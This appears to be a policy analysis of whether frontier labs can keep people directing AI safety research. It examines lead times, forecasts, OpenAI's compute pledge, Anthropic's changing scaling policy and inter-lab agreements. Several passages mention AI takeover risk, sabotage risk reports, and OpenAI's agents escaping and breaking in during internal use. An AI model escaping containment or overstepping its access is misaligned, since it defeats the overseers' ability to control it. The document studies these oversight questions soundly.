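| D | A few employees | Little or none | Judge a handful of the most urgent questions |

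Plan B probably gives people a few years at most. Copying human brains into software might take three to five years even with a huge amount of AI labor, and Greenblatt and Larsen consider it very hard to complete under Plan B. Only Plan A gives people enough time to direct safety research for long, while the other three plans give them time to prepare for when they stop directing it.

### The slowdown in AI 2027 and the forecasts of its authors

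*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has two endings. In one, the fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its newest model is misaligned and decides to slow down, even though a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. It takes that model out of use and brings in outside alignment researchers. It uses the time to build models whose written reasoning people can read and trust, so that people can again judge the models' safety research.

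Two months would hardly be enough for that. In the story, the US government also transfers much of other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, so the company can be careful and still move fast. A real lab couldn't count on such help.

For a while, events moved more slowly than the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the forecast pace, which they later revised to about 75%. METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this at under 4%.

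All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down substantially. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they restrict their full model to runs that match METR's estimate, the median arrival date is February 2027.

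These forecasts depend heavily on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company. Lifland and colleagues published them quickly and warned of possible errors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that there are many skeptics. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has made his own forecasts, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

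If the forecasts are even roughly right, a lab that plans to spend its lead at the critical moment has to be ready to do so in 2027. Lifland and colleagues want frontier labs to pause or slow down together, ideally followed by an international agreement. They don't expect the leading lab to solve the problem alone in the time it has.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter deals with the same problem from the runner-up's side. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people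 at most economically valuable work.

A leading lab's lead grows when its closest rival stops competing. A lab that is level with OpenAI and three months ahead of everyone else has no lead to spend. If OpenAI stopped competing, the lab would have a three-month lead and would also gain OpenAI's safety researchers, who could judge results.

According to the November forecasts, the leading labs may already meet the two-year condition. But OpenAI is one of them, and the clause applies only when another project gets close first. OpenAI would also decide whether that project was safety-conscious enough, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. When several labs are near the front, each can sincerely believe that the others should be helping it.

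### How a lab can lose its lead or fail to spend it

A lab can lose its lead overnight if somebody steals its best model. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's systems, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Lifland and colleagues think that if a lab trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights too. A thief with only the recipe still needs time and processors to train the model, but a thief with the weights catches up immediately. The longer a lab waits to use its lead, the more likely it is to lose it to theft first. If the risk of theft were 10% a month, the chance of getting through a year without one would be 28%.

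If poor security lets a rival advance mainly by copying the leader, the rival will slow down when the leader does, so the lead hardly shrinks. Greenblatt and Larsen point out that slowing down early is then "basically free", provided that American labs coordinate and China's own research is slow.

A lab also doesn't know how far behind its rivals are. It sees only the models they release, and their best ones, like the unreleased model OpenAI revealed in September, may have been running in private for months. A lab that is six months ahead but can be sure of only two will stop using its lead after two months if it is determined not to be overtaken.

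A developer with a lead also has a good reason, at almost any moment, to save it for later. Next month's models will do more safety research per day, and the risks will be easier to study. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay about whether to stop the race or try to survive it, describes the view that a serious pause will be impossible until there are frightening demonstrations of AI. People who hold this view would race to build systems capable of such demonstrations, use them to persuade world leaders, and only then spend the lead.

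If the value of a month of pause doubles every six months, it grows by about 12% each month. Waiting another month is then the better choice as long as the chance of losing the lead, or of going past the danger point without noticing, stays below about 11%. But nobody can measure that chance, and a lab that keeps estimating it at 5% will keep waiting even if it has risen to 20%.

Greenblatt and Larsen propose fixing the stopping point in advance by naming a level of capability. That works only if somebody can hold the lab to it. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which sets out how a responsible developer might divide its limited resources between goals over time, says its plan isn't meant to be enforceable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Greenblatt and Larsen also mention letting rivals overtake the lab while it puts all its resources into safety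 research those rivals can use, but they doubt any chief executive would agree.

### The gaps in late 2026

The leading American labs have similarly capable models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around September 1. If Fable 5.1 was the first model to reach that score, Google was about seven weeks behind.

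Chinese companies are further back, but estimates of the distance vary. The most recent is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each model whose weights anyone can download, it finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. Other estimates cover hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of Epoch AI's index, and *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports on British and American government tests. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) covers a report by Mozilla.

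| Model or group | What the estimate measures | Distance from the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | General ability, October | About 7 weeks | Calculated from Mantell and Stewart and Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General ability, December 3 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Chinese open-weight models | General ability | About 4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
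| Kimi K3 (China) | Hacking ability, July | Scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models | Shen |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | General ability, December 3 | 177 days | Raschka |

The gap also depends on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. For a lab deciding how long it can safely pause, 64 days is the more useful number.

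All these figures compare public models, and as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Test scores also don't measure everything a rival needs to take the lead. A Chinese company that matches an American model from September may still lack the processors to build the next one as quickly.

On these numbers, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a measurable lead over the other. Even a lab competing only with Google would have a lead of about seven weeks, or 1.6 months. That would cover the 1.4-month wait for human-directed safety work on one model in the earlier example, but not the 3.4-month wait at a lab that builds models twice as often. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run by at least six weeks would use up nearly all of that lead.

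The American labs as a group have a useful lead over Chinese developers. If all the American labs slowed to 60% of their current pace and the Chinese developers kept theirs, a three-month lead would last seven and a half months and a six-month lead would last fifteen. That would give people three to six extra months to judge safety research, but no single lab can use the lead this way while the other American labs continue at full pace.

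## What happened to earlier safety promises

A lab can promise in advance to keep people in charge of its safety research. That promise is hardest to keep when rivals are close and a new model is nearly ready, which is also when it matters most. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety and Anthropic's commitment to pause training are two precedents. Both committed a lab to giving up speed or money for safety, with no law or contract behind them, though neither was about who directs research.

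### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work during those four years. Compute means computing power, mostly specialized chips. Leike called the share "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

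OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and run it on a vast scale, rather than keep people in charge of safety research. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to the team is still a useful test of whether safety promises hold, because the team had to compete for chips with everyone else at the company.

Ten months later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Its quarterly computing budgets were far below 20%, and OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for more chips between budget meetings. In December 2023 the team published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, much the same problem that Anthropic gave its agents in April 2026. But the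 team lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike said much the same in public when he left, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after that, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for them. Another source said the team had had trouble from the beginning. On either account, the team's share of chips depended on persuading management, despite the public pledge.

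Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In posts quoted in The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*, he added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security, monitoring and alignment, and he doubted it was on course to get these right.

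OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 remaining members other jobs in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

OpenAI said it was moving the safety researchers into its wider research organization so that they wouldn't be cut off from it. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model have a better chance of changing it. But without a separate team they have no separate budget, and nobody can check whether they are getting the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised.

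Later teams with related work didn't last either. In October 2024, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026, it broke up its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's mission among staff and the public. Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes. His former team's original goal survived at OpenAI, since the automated researcher it plans for March 2028 is also meant to work on alignment.

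### What the 20% left open

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The South China Morning Post understood it as a fifth of whatever OpenAI secured over the whole period.

These interpretations imply very different amounts. In the table below, one unit is 1% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the last row assumes OpenAI's total doubles every year.

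| What the pledge could mean | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 20 units | 80 units |
| 5% in each year | 5 units | 20 units |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 unit | 20 units |
| 20% of a growing total | 20 units | 300 units |

On the third interpretation, OpenAI had hardly broken its promise when it disbanded the team, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and in theory it could still deliver. The pledge also covered computing power secured "to date", so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. If the total doubled every year, a fixed annual amount equal to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power in the first year would be only 2.5% in the fourth.

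OpenAI also expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could count chips the Superalignment team never used toward its promise. It described the new effort as separate from its safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT, but outsiders could not see what the chips were running.

OpenAI discouraged employees who could see whether it was keeping its promises from talking. Departing staff had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision, was embarrassed by it and had never enforced it. OpenAI named no penalty for missing its 20% compute pledge. In the end it faced resignations and bad publicity, which came only because some people talked anyway.

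### Anthropic's commitment to pause

When Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in September 2023, it required the company to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't get adequate safeguards ready in time.

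By May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to compare each model in pretraining with the model that had first required ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If nothing else reduced the risk enough, the company would delete the existing model's weights, though it expected temporary safeguards to make this very rare.

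Even this version had an exception, in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new text separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

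| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When safeguards aren't ready | Pause training until they are | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| When a rival goes ahead without them | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards and must admit the overall risk | No duty to delay unless Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Future safety work | Required safeguards, mostly undefined above ASL-3 | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
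| What outsiders see | Summaries of the company's assessments | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic must still delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument for itself. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their safety. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, the company will make a significant effort to catch up but need not delay.

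Neither situation seems to have applied in late 2026. Anthropic had no measurable lead over OpenAI, whose chief scientist had warned about the state of alignment at every lab. xAI had received a failing grade in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation has arisen, and warns that it often won't have enough information to be sure.

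The rule about matching competitors is a conditional commitment. In the stag hunt described earlier, it would help keep labs at the good equilibrium, where all of them are careful, but it wouldn't get them out of the bad one. If every lab adopted the rule while none had adequate safeguards, the rule wouldn't require any of them to change.

Yet Anthropic did postpone its next training run in November 2026. Neither rule appears to have required this. According to Anthropic's page on the policy, the company had clarified in version 3.1 in April that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it sees fit. It was also free not to pause, so the delay is evidence about Anthropic's leaders in November, not about what they or their successors would do under more pressure.

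### Would pausing alone help?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe. The least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

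Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons for the change. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies took so long that better models were out before they finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels may be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the later levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

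Whether pausing alone would backfire depends on how much safer the careful lab is than its rival. Suppose two labs are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 20% if the careful lab builds it and 40% if its rival does. The overall risk is 30%. If the careful lab stops, the risk rises to 40%, unless the rival uses the reduced pressure to be more careful. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival gets its own risk below 30%. If both labs started at 40%, any extra care by the rival would make the pause reduce the risk.

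In race models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan, rivals became more careful when one lab held back, and the risk of disaster fell. But neither model includes a lab that is inherently better at safety than the rest. Anthropic assumes in its argument that it is such a lab, and every other lab can assume the same about itself. Transformer found that none of the leading developers' chief executives seemed willing to slow down unless everyone else did.

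The argument is also about stopping altogether, whereas keeping people in charge of safety research only slows a lab down. A lab that gives up on a unilateral pause could still think the slower pace is worth it.

### The critics' case

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one of Anthropic's board members described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer toward the Sirens when he hears them. Critics of the change would say that a company promises to pause for a similar reason, because it expects to have good-sounding reasons not to pause when the time comes.

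On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark.

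The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they almost certainly didn't all want the old policy back. The statement damages Anthropic's reputation for care, and Anthropic largely conceded its strongest point by telling investors that its business depends on achieving recursive self-improvement. But the signatures can't show whether Anthropic's models are less safe than they would have been under version 2.2.

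Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is closer to direct evidence, because he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). But he criticized both companies for racing, and OpenAI had not dropped such a commitment, so the February change probably wasn't his main reason for leaving.

Another criticism is that Anthropic had been loosening its promises for some time. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On May 14 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The same month, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger ASL-3, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the day this became known. Anthropic published a reason for each change. It defended the narrower security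 standard by arguing that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. That is plausible, but a company isn't strongly bound by a standard it can revise days before it has to meet it.

Other labs have retreated too. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. "Boy oh boy has that changed," Tegmark told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A ban on military use is much clearer than a pledge of 20% of an undefined total, so clear wording evidently isn't enough to make a lab keep its promise.

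### Promises that Anthropic kept

Anthropic did what its policy required when Claude Opus 4 came out. Its evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The company couldn't establish that the model had passed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, but it activated them anyway. They included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs", and that the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers than it otherwise would have.

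Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this promise was tied to a product. Anthropic had made the safeguards a condition of launching the model, so everyone at the company who wanted the launch also needed the safety work to succeed. OpenAI could launch its products whether or not the Superalignment team got its chips. Anthropic's safeguards were also affordable, and the company abandoned the structure before reaching the levels where they might not have been. Its commitment to pause lasted 29 months, and its stated reasons for dropping it concern future costs rather than a pause it had found too painful.

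Anthropic made a smaller promise about AI that might undermine the research it takes part in. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. The policy didn't require this report, because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had promised the reports regardless of that conclusion because, as it admits, the conclusion was getting harder to reach and more subjective. Anybody could check that the report had been published, but not how good it was.

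Anthropic also reported some small failures. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. A three-day delay would not have broken a promise of only "regular" tests. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than well.

| Promise | What there was to measure | Deadline | Who could check | Result |
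|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | A share of an unclear total | Four years, with no milestones | OpenAI | Not delivered by the time the team closed, according to Kahn's sources |
| Anthropic's pause | Thresholds that proved ambiguous | Before training went further | Mainly Anthropic | Withdrawn before it forced a pause |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | A list of required protections | Before launch | Mainly Anthropic, though outsiders could attack the classifiers | Kept |
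| Anthropic's sabotage reports | One report for each qualifying model | None as exact as a launch date | Anyone | Kept for Opus 4.6 |

One company made all the promises that were kept, and it gave up fairly little to keep them. Its record shows that a lab can hold itself to modest safety measures without a law, but is weak evidence that it would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice.

### What a promise to keep people in charge would need

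A promise that "humans will remain in charge of our safety research" would be even vaguer than OpenAI's 20% pledge. A lab would have to say what it is counting. For example, it could promise that for every safety result it relies on in deciding to train or release a model, a named employee chose the question, examined the evidence, and approved the conclusion. Counting only the results used in those decisions would make it harder for the lab to improve its figure by adding trivial projects or relabeling safety work as capabilities research.

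Employees can still sign without thinking, just as Anthropic's teams met a testing schedule by letting the quality of the tests slip. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft that exists formally but hardly affects decisions. It describes reviewers who have too little time or can't stop a project. Because the study relies on public documents and reports, it can't establish how much competition is to blame. Both problems could easily affect people who review AI's research, so a lab should also publish how long its reviewers spend on each result and how often they reject the AI's conclusion.

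The promise should also include dates. OpenAI already set its computing budgets every quarter, and a quarterly minimum would have exposed the shortfall by the end of 2023, when Leike and most of his colleagues were still there to object. A lab should have to give notice before changing the promise. Anthropic's board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to Slashdot, and the company announced it on the day it took effect. With six months' notice, employees, customers and lawmakers could have responded while the old rule still applied.

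Somebody outside the lab has to see the figures, and Anthropic has moved in this direction since it dropped the pause. Version 3.0 requires outsiders with no financial interest in the company to review some risk reports. Since April 2026, the trust that elects most of its board can request such reviews and must approve the reviewer. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a model. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also give explicit approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too.

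A lab has to face a penalty for breaking a safety promise, and customers are unlikely to impose one. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after it dropped its commitment to pause. A lab could put money into a fund that it forfeits if it breaks the promise, or give an outside body the power to delay a release.

The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma give an idea of how large the penalty for breaking a promise must be. If a lab's rival keeps people in charge, the lab gets 5 by automating and 4 by keeping people in charge too, so any penalty above 1 is enough to make it keep its promise. If the rival has automated, the lab gets 2 by automating too and 0 by keeping people in charge, so the penalty has to be above 2. A lab that promises on its own therefore needs to put twice as much at stake as one whose rival is also bound.

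## Agreements between rival labs

A lab can more easily keep a promise to leave people in charge of its safety research if its rivals have made the same promise, because the lab then has less to gain by breaking it. During 2026 the heads of several labs called for the industry to slow down, and on September 29 six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Neither the calls nor the accord's reported terms commit a lab to having people direct its safety research. An agreement that did would need rules that are hard to evade and a way to start before each lab was certain of the others. It would also have to be legal under competition law.

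### What labs could agree to

| The rule | What it costs a signer | Easiest way around it | Effect on human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sign off before the lab trains a new model generation | Days or weeks per model | Sign without reading, or keep improving an old model | Protects the final decision |
| AI may not choose research directions | Little in 2026, more as models improve | Let AI write the shortlist | Protects the choice of questions |
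| A minimum share of computing power or staff goes to safety | Roughly in proportion to the share | Relabel product work as safety work | None from computing power, some from staff |
| A cap on the pace of development | Months of progress and revenue | Keep stronger models in-house | Gives people time, but doesn't require the lab to use it for human judgment |

If training for each new generation can't start until people have spent two weeks reviewing the safety evidence, the review lengthens a four-month development cycle by up to 12% and a two-month one by up to 23%. The delay shrinks if reviewers read results as they come in. But labs also improve existing models with further training, so a lab could make a lot of progress without starting anything it had to call a new generation. And if AI chose all the questions and wrote all the summaries, the person signing off could stop a model but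 would have little independent evidence for doing so.

Labs currently lose little by barring AI from choosing research directions, because people choose a question only once per project and models still have poor judgment about goals. Labs would lose more if models acquired the research taste that Anthropic expects them to develop. The bar is also hard to enforce, because a person who picks one of an agent's twenty proposals has formally chosen the direction. It would have to cover judging results as well, since people don't direct research if AI decides whether the answers to their questions are right.

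Minimum shares for safety research slow capabilities progress by a more predictable amount. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a lab that moves 20% of its research computing power from capabilities to safety slows its capabilities progress by about 10%. If it also moves 20% of its researchers, the slowdown is about 20%. Computing power alone doesn't keep humans in charge of the research, and OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted its 20% to build an automated researcher. A minimum number of experienced staff helps more, because a human-directed team is most likely to run short of people who can judge results.

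A cap on the pace of new models requires the largest sacrifice from a lab, though its rivals make the sacrifice too. In the earlier example, human-directed safety work took 5.4 months per model. A limit of one new model every six months would let people finish that work, while a limit of one every four months would leave 26% of it undone. If the cap covered only releases, a lab could still build stronger models and use them internally, and OpenAI's agents escaped during internal use. If it covered only the computing power used in training, a lab could still advance through better algorithms.

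A lab could also obey the cap and use the spare months to automate its safety research completely. A cap therefore needs a second rule that makes the lab wait for people to judge the results. The cap removes much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

### What the labs said and signed in 2026

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause for a while if the other leading developers did the same and there were systems to verify that they had. It thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

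On July 28, employees of frontier labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools for automated AI research. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

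The signers did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Neither company's endorsement included a promise about its own research.

In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist came closest to addressing human direction (Pachocki, 2026). He describes two responses to recursive self-improvement. Labs can strengthen alignment and monitoring as AI advances and "find ways to keep people in the loop", or they can coordinate to slow down until they trust those measures. He favors both. He wants labs' own safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies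 could enforce. Until such bars exist, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he names no threshold, and OpenAI decides what is needed. In the same essay he says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, use it on alignment and find ways for people to remain part of the process. This treats human involvement as a research problem for OpenAI to solve, which is much weaker than requiring people to choose the questions and judge the results.

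Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He wrote that labs must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to advance alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) describes the three parts of his plan:

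- Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- The US government lets American labs coordinate and set safety standards without breaking antitrust law.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that labs in China and elsewhere don't speed up while American labs slow down.

Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Altman quickly said that OpenAI would do the same, and wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific, according to accounts of that day.

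The White House Accord of September 29 has more signers and a different scope. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted four layers of oversight, which include internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) says it leaves open the possibility of later legislation.

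The deadlines came later, on December 3, when the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. The accord could help keep humans in charge of safety research if those standards included a record of who judged each safety result, but no reported term requires this.

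| Date in 2026 | Statement or agreement | Firmest commitment | Does it require human direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's statement on pausing | Expects to slow if others verifiably do | No |
| July 28 | *Pacing the Frontier* | None | No |
| September 6 | Pachocki's essay | OpenAI will withhold scaling "as needed" | No, though it is an aim |
| September 12 | Amodei's essay and the replies | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No |
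| September 29 | White House Accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Not in its reported terms |

Anthropic's postponed training run and OpenAI's two-week pause in July slowed some work. But Anthropic acted alone, and OpenAI was responding to a break-in by its own agents, so neither case shows that an agreement between labs has slowed any lab.

### Promises that depend on other labs

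Labs hesitate to restrain themselves because they might be the only ones to do it. In the earlier games, a lab that kept people in charge while its rival automated got a payoff of 0. A conditional commitment, which takes effect only if other named labs do the same, removes that outcome.

Suppose two labs can each sign a binding promise to keep people in charge as long as the other does, and each can immediately see what the other is doing. If both sign, each gets 4 points. If one signs and the other automates, the signer automates too and gets 2, the same as it would have without an agreement. Signing therefore never leaves a lab worse off, and it gains the lab two points if the other signs too. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma as well as in the stag hunt, because a lab that refuses to sign can no longer automate alone while its rival holds back.

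Whether a conditional promise to slow down ever takes effect can depend on its wording. "We will slow down on March 1 if you have signed this by then" takes effect when the last lab signs. "We will slow down once you have demonstrably slowed down" may never take effect, because if every lab promised that, all of them could keep racing for years without breaking their word. Anthropic's June statement is closer to the second wording, and it also depends on verification systems that don't yet exist. Anthropic notes that such systems took decades to build for other technologies.

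Requiring everyone to join can also stall an agreement. Say a lab will slow down only if all five of its main rivals do, and each rival is 80% likely to join, independently of the others. The chance that all five join is 33%. If four out of five are enough, it is 74%. International treaties have differed in the same way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has never entered into force. The Paris climate agreement needed any 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of emissions, and it entered into force within a year of its adoption.

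A lower threshold for how many labs must sign lets some rivals stay out, so it suits rules that don't put signers at much of a disadvantage. A rule requiring people to judge the safety results behind each new model might work if four of six labs signed. A strict cap on pace probably wouldn't if the other two were as advanced as the leaders.

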